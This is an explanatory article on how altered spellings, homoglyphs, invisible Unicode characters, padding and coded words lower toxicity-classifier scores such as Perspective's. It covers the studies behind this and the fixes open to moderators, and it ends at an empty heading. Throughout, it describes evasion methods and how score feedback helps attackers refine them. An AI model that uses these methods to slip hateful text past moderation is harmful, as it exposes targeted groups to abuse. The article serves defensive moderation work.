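# Altered spelling and coded words in hateful text: how they lower toxicity scores and what moderators can do

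## What a toxicity score is and how moderation uses it

Websites that publish comments receive more than their staff can read, so many use software to sort them first. The software often uses a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how likely readers are to find a piece of text abusive. The score comes from a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. A site may remove a comment with a high score or hold it for a moderator, but it usually publishes low-scoring comments without review. People who post hateful text therefore have a reason to change its spelling or replace its words with code, so that the score drops while the intended readers still understand.

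### From human ratings to a number

The best-documented example is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sends it a text and gets back a toxicity score, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. Because this definition depends on how readers react, Jigsaw had to ask readers about their reactions.

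Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments. For one early dataset, 5,000 workers rated about 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that, for the main toxicity model, at least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw then merged their answers into one label. According to its developer documentation, which the software project ModsysML reproduces, three to ten people rate each comment, and if six out of ten call it toxic, its label is 0.6.

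The next step is a model that predicts such labels for comments nobody has rated. The version that Rieder and Skop studied turned each word into a list of numbers that captured how the word is used in large bodies of text, and a neural network learned which combinations went with high labels. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, present a successor that reads raw bytes, the codes in which a computer stores characters, partly because models with a fixed vocabulary cope badly with misspellings and emoji. Its training data came to 38 million human-labelled records, with a heavy skew towards English. During training the model pays a penalty for each wrong prediction. For a label y and a prediction p, the penalty (the cross-entropy loss) is

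−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p equals y. A comment with the label 0.6 therefore pulls the model's output towards 0.6, both for that comment and for others that resemble it. A toxicity score is in this sense an estimate from resemblance to comments that people rated earlier.

Jigsaw's documentation says a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Rieder and Skop stress that this is a likelihood and not a measure of severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled but grave threat. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, doubt that the score can be read even as a likelihood. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a collection that was half toxic, which is unlike any real comment section. The raters' instructions also departed from the published definition by letting raters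 mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, whether or not it would make anyone leave. Ratings also vary with who the raters are. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds that a participant rated a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high if the participant identified as LGBTQ+, other factors being equal.

People who run moderation systems are safer treating scores as a way to rank comments. A comment at 0.9 is a better candidate for review than one at 0.6, but each site has to count for itself how many of the comments above 0.9 are abusive.

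### Toxicity and hate speech

Hate speech and toxicity overlap but are not the same. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page describes hate speech as communication that attacks or demeans people for their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of their identity. This is a working definition; international human rights law has no universal one. "You are an idiot" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but not hateful by the UN's. A paragraph arguing that followers of some religion should lose the right to vote is hateful even if it is politely worded.

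Classifiers miss some hateful posts and flag others that aren't hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, among the 0.5% of tweets that detection models scored as most hateful, on average 38% were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. All five missed too much implicit hate, which works through stereotype, irony or coded messages. They also flagged too much counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate, often in similar words. Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, found similar problems when they tested Perspective on about 3,600 German-language posts from Telegram and Twitter. It recognised antisemitic posts as toxic at a basic level,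 but had critical weaknesses with less explicit antisemitism and with posts that criticised antisemitism.

Some hateful text gets a low toxicity score even when no one has altered it. An operator who uses the score to find hate speech will therefore miss some of it, and will miss more when people alter their text.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and LLM moderators

The oldest kind of automated moderation is the word list, where software acts on any text that contains a listed word. This method is cheap, and anyone can see why the software acted. But a list that includes "idiot" will also stop a comment about Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, and it will miss any insult that isn't on it.

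A trained classifier such as Perspective weighs all the words of a text together, so it can in principle distinguish a word's use in a novel from its use in an insult. It can also learn misleading associations from its training data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues note that in Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because the word "gay" had appeared so often in abusive comments.

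The newest kind is the LLM moderator, a large language model that receives a post together with a written policy and judges whether the post breaks it. Some developers have built models specially for this, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. A site can change its rules by rewriting the policy, without collecting new ratings. But Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that whoever writes the prompt now defines abuse, and that few people keep track of prompt versions. An LLM moderator may return a verdict or a number. The number is a toxicity score like any other, and the site still has to decide how high it must be before moderators act.

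### Thresholds and errors

The threshold is the score above which the system acts on a post. In an invented example, a forum receives 10,000 comments in a day, 200 of them abusive, and tries two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Abusive comments missed | 40 | 100 |
| Acceptable comments flagged (false positives) | 240 | 25 |
| Acceptable comments left alone | 9,560 | 9,775 |
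| Recall | 160 of 200 = 80% | 100 of 200 = 50% |
| Precision | 160 of 400 = 40% | 100 of 125 = 80% |

Recall is the share of abusive comments that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive. A false positive is an acceptable comment that the system flags. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 results in 215 fewer false positives, but the system misses 60 more abusive comments.

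Precision at 0.7 is low because acceptable comments outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1. The system wrongly flags only about 2.4% of acceptable comments, but that is 240 of 9,800, more than the 200 abusive comments in the whole sample. Academic test sets usually contain a far larger share of abuse than real traffic does, so results on them tend to overstate how well a classifier will perform in use. *HateDay* (2024) compared such test sets with a representative sample of one day on Twitter. For Kenya, Perspective's average precision in finding hate speech (precision averaged over the whole range of thresholds) was 31.6% on the academic sets and 9.1% on the day's tweets.

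*HateDay* also gives a formula for the workload. The share of all posts that people must review equals recall times the base rate (the share of posts that are abusive), divided by precision. At the lower threshold in the table, this is 0.8 × 0.02 / 0.4, or 4% of comments, which is 400 a day. At the higher threshold, it is 1.25%, or 125 a day.

The trade-off between precision and recall remains in newer models. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 alongside open-source classifiers and Perspective, and GPT-5.1 also reached high recall only at very low precision.

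### What a score decides

The bluntest way to use a score is to block any post above the threshold before it appears. Jigsaw advises against leaving this to Perspective alone because such models will always make some mistakes, but the option is easy to find. A forum add-on described in ThemeHouse's *Google Perspective Integration Options* lets an administrator choose between notifying the writer, sending the post to a queue and blocking it outright.

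Jigsaw mainly intended the scores to be used for sorting comments for human review. Its documentation suggests that a site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for a person to check. A publisher with a large team might read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's prediction is uncertain. With the scores, the New York Times was able to triple the number of articles open to comments, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. The weakness of publishing everything below 0.9 is that no moderator looks at those comments unless a reader complains.

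Some sites warn the writer before sending a comment to moderators. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the commenting software Talk shows a warning when a comment scores above the default threshold of 0.8 and gives the writer a chance to revise it. If the new version scores below the threshold, it appears as normal; otherwise, it goes to the moderators. The warning may well make people more polite, but a determined writer also learns from it that the first wording scored too high, and can see from a second attempt whether the change was enough.

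Outside moderation, social scientists run millions of posts through a classifier to measure how abusive a platform or a debate has become. AI developers use scores to test what their language models write and to filter the text they train those models on. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, warned in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that such filtering is easy to overdo. Harassers target some groups so often that removing toxic text also removes much of the text about those groups, and the resulting model may be unable to talk about them.

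### The closure of Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw says more than 1,000 partners have used the service, almost two billion times a day. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the Discourse forum software are already discussing replacing Perspective with general-purpose LLMs.

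Researchers stand to lose Perspective as a measuring tool. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 paper collects 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 18 critiqued the tool, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other systems, 50 measured online discussion with it, 29 filtered training data with it, and 61 evaluated language models with it. The last two uses become circular when a developer filters a model's training data with Perspective and then evaluates the model with it, because any error in the scores then looks like good performance.

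The most important finding for moderators is that retraining the model can greatly change its scores. Jigsaw had good reason to update the model from time to time, since slurs and coded language keep changing, but it did not publish a log of changes or let users stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to provoke language models into abuse. When other researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. Moderators using a fixed threshold of 0.8 would have no way of knowing that an update had changed what that score meant.

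Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are so well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that nobody can inspect closed competitors in the same way, so its record doesn't show that it was worse than its rivals. They find no ready replacement. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own data, and the model behind OpenAI's moderation service may change while the name stays the same. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. They have also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a fixed baseline for comparing successors. An operator about to switch can use these scores to see where an old threshold would fall on a new scale.

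### When a low score counts as evasion

Altered text is text in which someone has changed characters or words but readers can still recover the meaning. In 2017, the year Perspective launched, researchers showed that small spelling changes could lower its scores. For moderation purposes, evasion requires both that the score falls below the threshold and that the intended readers still understand the text.

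Suppose a system flags posts that score 0.8 or higher, and "You are an idiot", standing in for something hateful, has an invented score of 0.92. If a respelling lowers the score to 0.85, the system still flags the post. If the writer replaces "idiot" with random letters and the score drops to 0.05, the post gets through but no longer insults anyone. A respelling evades moderation only if it scores below 0.8 and its intended readers still read it as "idiot".

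## The kinds of alteration and the limit that readers set

A writer can alter the insult "idiot" without losing its meaning by swapping a letter for a look-alike, misspelling the word, expressing the insult in other words, burying it in friendly text, or using a code that only one group knows. These changes lower a toxicity score for different reasons and require different fixes, so a moderator with a suspicious post should first identify which kind of change the writer made.

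### Where the change lies

| Where the change lies | Mild example | What a reader sees | What reaches the classifier | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character's computer code | "idiot" with a Cyrillic letter in place of the first "i" | "idiot", apparently unchanged | A string that mixes two alphabets and doesn't match "idiot" | Replace look-alike characters with standard letters before scoring |
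| The visible spelling | "id1ot", "idiooot" | A misspelt or stylised "idiot" | An unfamiliar string | Correct the spelling before scoring, and train the classifier on misspelt text |
| The word | "You have the brains of a teapot" | An insult in other words | Ordinary words that seldom appear in abusive comments | Train on reworded insults, or use a model that is better at reading whole sentences |
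| The surrounding text | "idiot" in the middle of three friendly paragraphs | An insult with padding around it | Mostly harmless words | Score each sentence as well as the whole post |
| A shared code | "lighthouse", on a forum whose members use it to mean "idiot" | Insiders see an insult, outsiders a lighthouse | An ordinary word | Keep a current list of coded terms, and ask someone who knows the group |

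The Cyrillic letter in the first row is a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different computer code. Replacing it with the standard letter is an example of normalisation, which means rewriting text into a standard form before scoring it.

A moderator can often find the right row by undoing one kind of change at a time and scoring the post again. The first step is to retype the post exactly as it looks on the screen. This changes nothing visible, so if the score jumps, the original contained characters with unexpected codes. If it doesn't, the moderator can correct the spelling, and then score the suspicious sentence on its own. In an invented example, a post scores 0.35, still scores 0.35 after retyping, and rises to 0.91 once the spelling is corrected, which shows that the change was in the spelling.

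Rewording and shared codes are harder to confirm in this way. Replacing "lighthouse" with "idiot" will raise the score of any post, including one about a lighthouse, so the increase doesn't show what the writer meant. The moderator has to look at how the group uses the word. The two rows differ in whether an outsider could guess the meaning. Most people can work out the remark about the teapot from ordinary English, but the coded meaning of "lighthouse" has to be learned. Emoji can belong in either row.

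Some posts belong in several rows. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sorted the coded expressions in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts into 11 mechanisms with 33 sub-types. Of the 1,737 expressions they found, 257 (14.8%) combined two or more mechanisms. One was "161", which stands for Anti-Fascist Action. The name is abbreviated to AFA, and each letter becomes its position in the alphabet. A repair that undoes only one step won't recover the name.

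In the same data, the two annotators' agreement on the mechanism, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that trained people can apply a scheme like this consistently. They found substitutions based on sound in 331 posts and changes to the letters themselves in 151. These counts don't measure how common each kind is on the two platforms, because the researchers deliberately collected many posts with suspected coded terms. Still, an operator who only cleans up characters will leave many disguised words untouched. The scheme has no class for padding, because padding doesn't disguise any word, but *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes added text among its nine types of alteration.

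The mix of changes also depends on the writing system. A Chinese character often consists of smaller parts, and *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) describes writers splitting one character into two side by side, replacing or dropping a part, or using the traditional form where readers expect the simplified one. None of these has a close English equivalent. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse among fans of romance games, found that nearly 40% of the toxic passages on the Chinese platform Weibo used some variation. Abbreviations, such as "sb" for an insult that means "idiot", accounted for 6.6% and substitutions by sound or appearance for 5.0%, so most of the variation was of other kinds. A cleaning tool designed for English will probably miss much of this on a Chinese forum.

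### What the writer knows about the classifier

Two writers may make the same change with very different knowledge of the system. One has guessed that "id1ot" might get through, while the other has tried fifty versions and kept the one with the lowest score. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a reference work from the US standards agency, sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to submit texts and see the results. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers and training data. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

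A black-box attacker who sees scores learns much more from each attempt than one who sees only whether the post appeared, because scores show whether a change helped a little even when the post is still above the threshold. According to NIST, recent automated methods can succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. That figure covers many kinds of classifiers, not toxicity classifiers in particular, but it gives operators a reason to keep scores private and to notice when one account submits hundreds of near-identical posts. The commenting software Talk warns writers when their comments score too high but does not show them the score.

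Attackers don't always need access to the system itself. NIST also describes attacks that an attacker develops on a substitute model and then transfers to the real one, which work because different models tend to make similar mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues advise operators to replace Perspective with a downloadable model, but anyone else can download that model too. Operators who follow this advice should assume that a determined writer can study the model's inner workings, and should not rely on keeping their choice of model secret.

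Few evaders seem to use mathematical optimisation. NIST recounts a study of a commercial tool that detects fraudulent web pages from their appearance. Among 4,600 samples that the tool had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. The sample can't show that optimised attacks are rare, because an attack good enough to make the tool confident would not have been among the uncertain cases. Still, an operator with limited time should probably deal with the simple changes first.

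### Deliberate changes, typos and habits

An odd spelling is weak evidence of an attempt to evade moderation. People hit the wrong key, write as they speak, and stretch words for effect. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that linguists treat much non-standard spelling as a matter of style and identity rather than error. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that people often repeat letters, hyphenate and capitalise parts of words for emphasis. They also found that many misspellings produced by attack software never appear in real comments.

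Even a deliberate disguise may be harmless. Algospeak is substitute wording that people use to avoid automated moderation, whether or not the moderation they fear exists. Someone who writes "unalive" for "kill" may be threatening a person, or may be discussing a friend's suicide and worried that the platform will hide the post. Firoozfar and colleagues' scheme therefore describes how a writer hid a meaning and how a reader can recover it, but not why the writer hid it or whether the message does any harm.

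Moderators can look at the pattern of misspellings. If an account misspells words of every kind, the writer is probably careless, hurried or writing in dialect. If only the insults are misspelled, or if someone resubmits a rejected post with one letter changed, the change is more likely to be deliberate. These are only clues, since plenty of people write "id1ot" as a joke.

A classifier can fail on "id1ot" whether the writer was trying to avoid detection or joking, and in both cases software can restore the spelling before scoring. Intent matters later, when someone decides what to do about the post. A rule against unusual spelling in itself would penalise dialect speakers, learners of the language and people who use algospeak to protect themselves.

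### How much change readers tolerate

Readers can recognise words despite surprisingly large changes to their spelling. In an experiment described in *Breaking the boundaries*, people recognised "MATERIAL" faster after a very brief glimpse of "M4T3R14L", in which digits replace similar-looking letters. Readers can also understand words whose inner letters are out of order. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, asked how language models can handle such text, given that "form" and "from" are indistinguishable if the order of their inner letters is ignored. They found that scrambling harmed the performance of BERT, an older language model, less than expected.

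No simple rule predicts when an altered word stops being readable. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers pairs of altered words without the originals. The workers said which of the two was easier to read, or that both or neither were legible. A statistical model based solely on how many letters had changed and how far the new text was from the original agreed with the researchers' own judgements only 56.7% of the time. Legibility evidently also depends on which letters change and what replaces them.

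The workers didn't always agree with each other either. On the test pairs, all three gave the same answer 49.1% of the time, two agreed on 43.6%, and all three differed on 7.3%. They saw single words, whereas readers of a comment have the rest of the sentence to help them. After "You are an", a word that starts with "id" leaves little doubt. Seth and colleagues note that context and background knowledge affect how much alteration a reader can tolerate. An operator therefore can't assume, without asking readers, that a word with, for example, three changed letters is too garbled to do harm.

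### The trade-off between being understood and being detected

If a small change doesn't lower the score enough, the writer can make a bigger one, but then fewer readers will understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turn this trade-off into a pair of curves. One gives the share of readers who understand a text, and the other gives the probability that a detector flags it. Both fall as the amount of alteration grows. Each has the shape of a backwards S, nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. The formula for understanding is

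U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

where d is the amount of alteration, such as the number of altered words, and U(d) is the share of readers who still understand. When d equals β, the exponent is zero and U is exactly one half, so β marks the halfway point. The other constant, α, sets how steeply the curve falls. The researchers fit a curve of the same form to detection, with its own values of α and β.

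The "majority understandable modulation" point is the paper's term for the halfway point for understanding. For a single text, it is the smallest amount of alteration at which fewer than half of the readers in a given group can recover the meaning. Averaging over many texts gives the figure for the group. The paper sometimes uses the same term for the halfway point of detection, so anyone who quotes a figure from it should check which curve it belongs to.

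To test the idea, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. A researcher altered each sentence with seven strategies: respelling that produced a non-word, respelling that produced an existing word, abbreviations, emoji, paraphrase, code words, and spellings based on sound. Each strategy had five levels, which altered from about 10% to about 50% of the words, for a total of 700 items.

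Seven language models then judged whether each item contained misinformation and, as stand-ins for readers, tried to restore the original words. A restoration counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and recovery of the words fell significantly in 33.

The clearest example is the result for code words with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Half the items went undetected at about 2.7 code words per sentence. With the fitted values (α = 1.48, β = 2.71), the formula gives a detection rate of about 93% with one code word, 39% with three and 13% with four. The model also served as the stand-in reader, and its ability to recover the meaning fell much sooner, with a halfway point of only 0.85 code words.

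The figure of 2.7 is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives 3.7 for the same measurement. With either figure, recovery of code words reached its halfway point before detection did. Across the seven models, recovery reached that point at between 0.5 and 1.2 words, and detection at 1.7 or more.

Respelling into non-words had a very different result. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of these items at the highest level of alteration and could still restore most of the words. Sound-based spellings also stayed recoverable, and detection fell to half only at the edge of the tested range. Fillies and colleagues' explanation is that conventions such as "3" for "e" are so widespread that language models have learned them. An older classifier with a fixed vocabulary may do much worse, so these results may not hold for the model an operator already uses.

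Hate speech may not follow the same curves. The sentences were about COVID-19, and a model can detect a false medical claim partly by using medical knowledge, which doesn't help it detect contempt for a group of people. The test used only 20 original sentences, all in English. One researcher wrote the alterations, whereas in real communities many people try out wordings and keep those that others understand.

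Using models in place of readers is a bigger problem. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) gave altered Chinese idioms and English words, which people could still read, to models that read text from images. The models did almost perfectly on clean text but failed badly on the altered versions. People may therefore understand more than the models in the COVID-19 experiment did. The scoring may also understate what people understand. A reader can understand "the thing you wear over your mouth" without guessing whether the original word was "mask" or "face covering", but the experiment would count one of those guesses as a failure. The halfway point for paraphrase, which was 0.76 altered words with GPT-4o-mini, is probably far too low for human readers.

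The general trade-off is more believable than any of these numbers, because strangers will stop understanding a text if it is altered enough. An operator would have to ask human readers to find where that limit lies for a particular kind of hateful text.

### Why insiders can go further

Nobody had agreed on the experiment's code words beforehand, so the models could only infer their meaning from the rest of the sentence. Members of a group that already shares a code don't have to do this. Fillies and colleagues describe the difference as a shift in the curve for understanding, in which shared background increases β, so the group can follow more heavily altered text. The curve for detection stays where it is unless the detector has also learned the code.

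An invented example shows how much the reader can matter when the text and the classifier stay the same. A post contains three code words, and the classifier detects such posts 39% of the time, as in the fitted curve above. Let α be 1.5 for all readers, and let β be 1 for strangers and 4 for insiders. By the formula, 5% of strangers and 82% of insiders understand the post. Multiplying these shares by the 61% chance that the post goes undetected shows that the message gets through to about 3% of strangers and 50% of insiders.

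Psychologists have used a simple game to study how such private codes form. Two people look at the same set of abstract shapes, and one describes a shape so that the other can pick it out. The speaker needs a long description at first, perhaps "the one like a person skating with one leg in the air", but after a few rounds "the skater" is enough. *From partners to populations* (2021) calls this shortening the best-known result of these games. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs of players became more accurate and used fewer words for the shapes that kept coming back. Descriptions of shapes they had seldom discussed shortened less, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the change.

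The short labels barely help people who join late. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) summarises earlier findings that labels don't carry over to a new partner, although the original pair keeps using them and readily extends them to similar objects. If online groups behave the same way, they will coin new terms modelled on old ones, and members will understand them at once. A list of known terms would then always be somewhat out of date. Hate codes also have other origins, including symbols that extremist movements used long before the internet.

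Private codes also limit a writer's audience, because newcomers have to learn them and a message that only members understand won't persuade the general public. Fillies and colleagues conclude that moderators benefit when toxic writers have to move from free paraphrase to more formal codes, which are easier to detect and which fewer outsiders can follow. This argument depends on the writers wanting the largest possible audience. That is a reasonable assumption for misinformation on a big platform, but less so for a hateful group that mainly wants to talk to its own members or to intimidate targets who have learned the code.

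Moderators are often strangers to the groups whose posts they review, so a moderator who finds nothing wrong with a post about lighthouses may have missed a coded insult that its intended readers would recognize. Likewise, when researchers measure how often altered text evades a classifier, the people who check whether the text is still understandable need to know what its intended readers know.

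## How altered characters lower a score

A reader can see that "idiiot" is "idiot" with an extra letter, but a classifier works with numbers that represent pieces of text, and the extra letter can change which pieces it gets.

### From letters to a score

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbered characters; the letter "i", for example, has the number 105. Most classifiers first split this sequence into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually has its own token, but the software splits an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, while the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives a similar example with "development". With one letter missing, the word breaks into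 "de", "vel" and "oment". With an extra letter in the middle, it breaks into four pieces, including "elf".

Some misspellings do less damage. "Robustnesss", an example in *Adv-BERT* (2020), splits into "robust", "ness" and "s", which keeps the meaning in the first piece. Misspellings do more damage in older classifiers that store only whole words, because these replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, making a misspelt insult identical to a misspelt compliment.

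The classifier then looks up each token's vector, the list of numbers it learned for that token in training. The vector for "idiot" reflects the many abusive comments that contain the word. If "idiiot" splits into, say, "id", "ii" and "ot", the vectors for those pieces reflect the other text they appear in, such as discussions of identity cards.

Finally, the classifier combines the vectors into a total amount of evidence and converts the total into a score. The simplest kind of classifier, a logistic regression, does this by giving each word a fixed weight and adding the weights up. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, trained one on about 1.8 million comments, and of all the words it learned, "idiot" had the strongest association with toxicity. The formula that turns the total, z, into a score is

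score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which gives 0.5 when z is zero and approaches 0 or 1 as z becomes very negative or very positive.

The following example uses invented weights. A comment with nothing abusive in it has a baseline score of −2.0. The known word "idiot" adds 3.66, while the fragments of "idiiot" together add only 0.6.

| Comment | Total evidence (z) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No insult | −2.0 | 0.12 |
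| "idiot" | −2.0 + 3.66 = 1.66 | 0.84 |
| "idiiot" | −2.0 + 0.6 = −1.4 | 0.20 |
| "idiot" and a second insult worth 3.0 | −2.0 + 3.66 + 3.0 = 4.66 | 0.99 |
| "idiiot" and the same second insult | −2.0 + 0.6 + 3.0 = 1.6 | 0.83 |

Respelling "idiot" removes 3.06 units of evidence whether or not the comment contains another insult. If "idiot" is the only insult, the score falls far below a threshold of 0.8. If a second insult remains in plain spelling, the comment still scores 0.83 and the system flags it. Respelling is therefore most likely to keep a comment from being flagged when its score depends on a single word.

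Modern classifiers are neural networks that adjust each token's vector based on the tokens around it, rather than simply adding up fixed weights. A network could in principle use "You are an" to predict that an insult comes next. But it has to learn this from examples, and Kurita and colleagues point out that the standard collections of comments contain few disguised insults, because the comments come from places without a toxicity filter, where nobody had a reason to disguise an insult.

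Networks also rely heavily on a few words. *Adv-BERT* tested this by having BERT classify film reviews as positive or negative. BERT was right 92.9% of the time on clean text. A single typo lowered its accuracy to 91.7% when it was in the least informative word, 86.1% when it was in a random word, and 69.0% when it was in the most informative word.

Kurita and colleagues found a similar effect in toxicity classification. When they altered characters only in words associated with toxicity, BERT's recall fell from 0.91 to 0.61 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.72 to 0.31 on a collection of tweets. To check that the comments were still abusive, they asked ten people to rate 200 comments, showing each person either the original or an altered version. The altered versions included added words as well as changed characters. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference, so unreadable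 insults probably didn't cause the drop in recall.

### The 2017 test of Perspective

On 23 February 2017, Jigsaw opened a website where anyone could type in a phrase and see its toxicity score. Four days later, according to the University of Washington, a team of the university's engineers posted a paper showing how easily the scores could be lowered. *Deceiving Google’s Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration of this weakness and one of the oldest. The team took nine abusive phrases from the website and made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the insults. Separately, they turned each phrase into its opposite, mostly by adding "not".

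| Phrase, or the end of it | Original | Insult respelt | Phrase negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you're an idiot" | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% | 84% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | 13% | 65% |
| Range for all nine phrases | 79–91% | 2–20% | 65–84% |

A system with a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged all nine originals and none of the respelt versions. It would also have flagged seven of the nine negated phrases, which the researchers considered harmless. Every negated phrase scored far higher than every respelt version, so any threshold low enough to catch even one respelt version would also have flagged all nine negated phrases.

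Heavy reliance on single words would explain both failures. In the invented example above, suppose that "not" has a weight of −0.67. "You're not an idiot" then has a total of 0.99 and a score of 0.73. A classifier that adds up fixed weights subtracts the same amount wherever "not" appears, so it can't make the word reverse the meaning of "idiot". A much larger negative weight would fix this sentence, but it would also wrongly lower the score of "You are not welcome here, idiot". Perspective was more complex than this, but its scores also depended mostly on whether a known insult was present, and much less on the meaning of the sentence.

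Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that a respelling that lowered the score of one phrase lowered the score of others. This fits the explanation above, because a change that worked in one sentence would be less likely to work in another if the score depended more on the whole sentence. Once one person on a site finds a respelling that works, many others can use it.

The experiment doesn't show how often altered text would have evaded Perspective, because the researchers picked nine phrases and tried different changes until the scores dropped. Estimating an evasion rate takes many more texts, which is why later test collections such as HateCheck, a set of short sentences for testing hate speech classifiers, include altered spellings. The researchers also report that Perspective handled random misspellings of abusive words fairly well, and that it gave most misspelt or meaningless words a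 score of 34% when they appeared alone. Some of the negated phrases are also less innocent than others. "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" is an odd thing to write, and some readers might reasonably suspect sarcasm.

### Text that looks normal on the screen

A moderator can see that "idiiot" is misspelled, but some other alterations are invisible to a reader. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, had 143,859 characters in 2021 because it covers the world's writing systems as well as symbols and emoji. Many are homoglyphs, characters that look alike, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Unicode also includes characters that have no visible shape and others that control how the surrounding text appears. These have legitimate uses, such as handling two reading directions in one line when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase.

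The classifier receives the numeric code for each character, not its appearance on screen. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes how altered characters affect the tokeniser. If a word contains a homoglyph, the tokeniser may find a rare token that matches the unusual spelling, and the vector for that token will be poor because the model has rarely processed it. Otherwise, the tokeniser may use the "unknown" token. An invisible character inside a word can make the tokeniser split the word into pieces, just as a visible typo can.

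Boucher and colleagues tested an open-source toxicity classifier from IBM on 250 comments that people had labelled as toxic. They tried four kinds of change that readers can't see, with at most five changes per comment. Homoglyphs and two kinds of control character reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the tokeniser discarded them. The researchers repeated the test on Perspective with 50 comments and found it vulnerable too. In one example, the toxicity score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the sentence looked the same.

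The researchers could see the classifier's scores and used an automated search to choose the changes, so these results are close to a worst case. Still, the search took only 18 seconds per comment on average. The weakness also extends beyond toxicity models. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), homoglyphs cut a model's detection rate for AI-written text from 100% to 59%.

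A writer who changes visible spelling to avoid detection risks not being understood. Invisible changes avoid this risk because readers see an ordinary sentence. But because these changes add nothing that readers can see, moderators can usually remove them through normalisation without losing any of the meaning.

When a plainly worded insult scores 0.08, the tool can seem to be malfunctioning until a moderator retypes the insult in ordinary letters and the score rises. Review tools could help by marking words that mix alphabets or contain invisible characters. Mixed alphabets within a word are less likely to be accidental than a typo, but multilingual keyboards and copied text can cause them, so a mark should lead to a closer look rather than a penalty.

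### What changed after 2017

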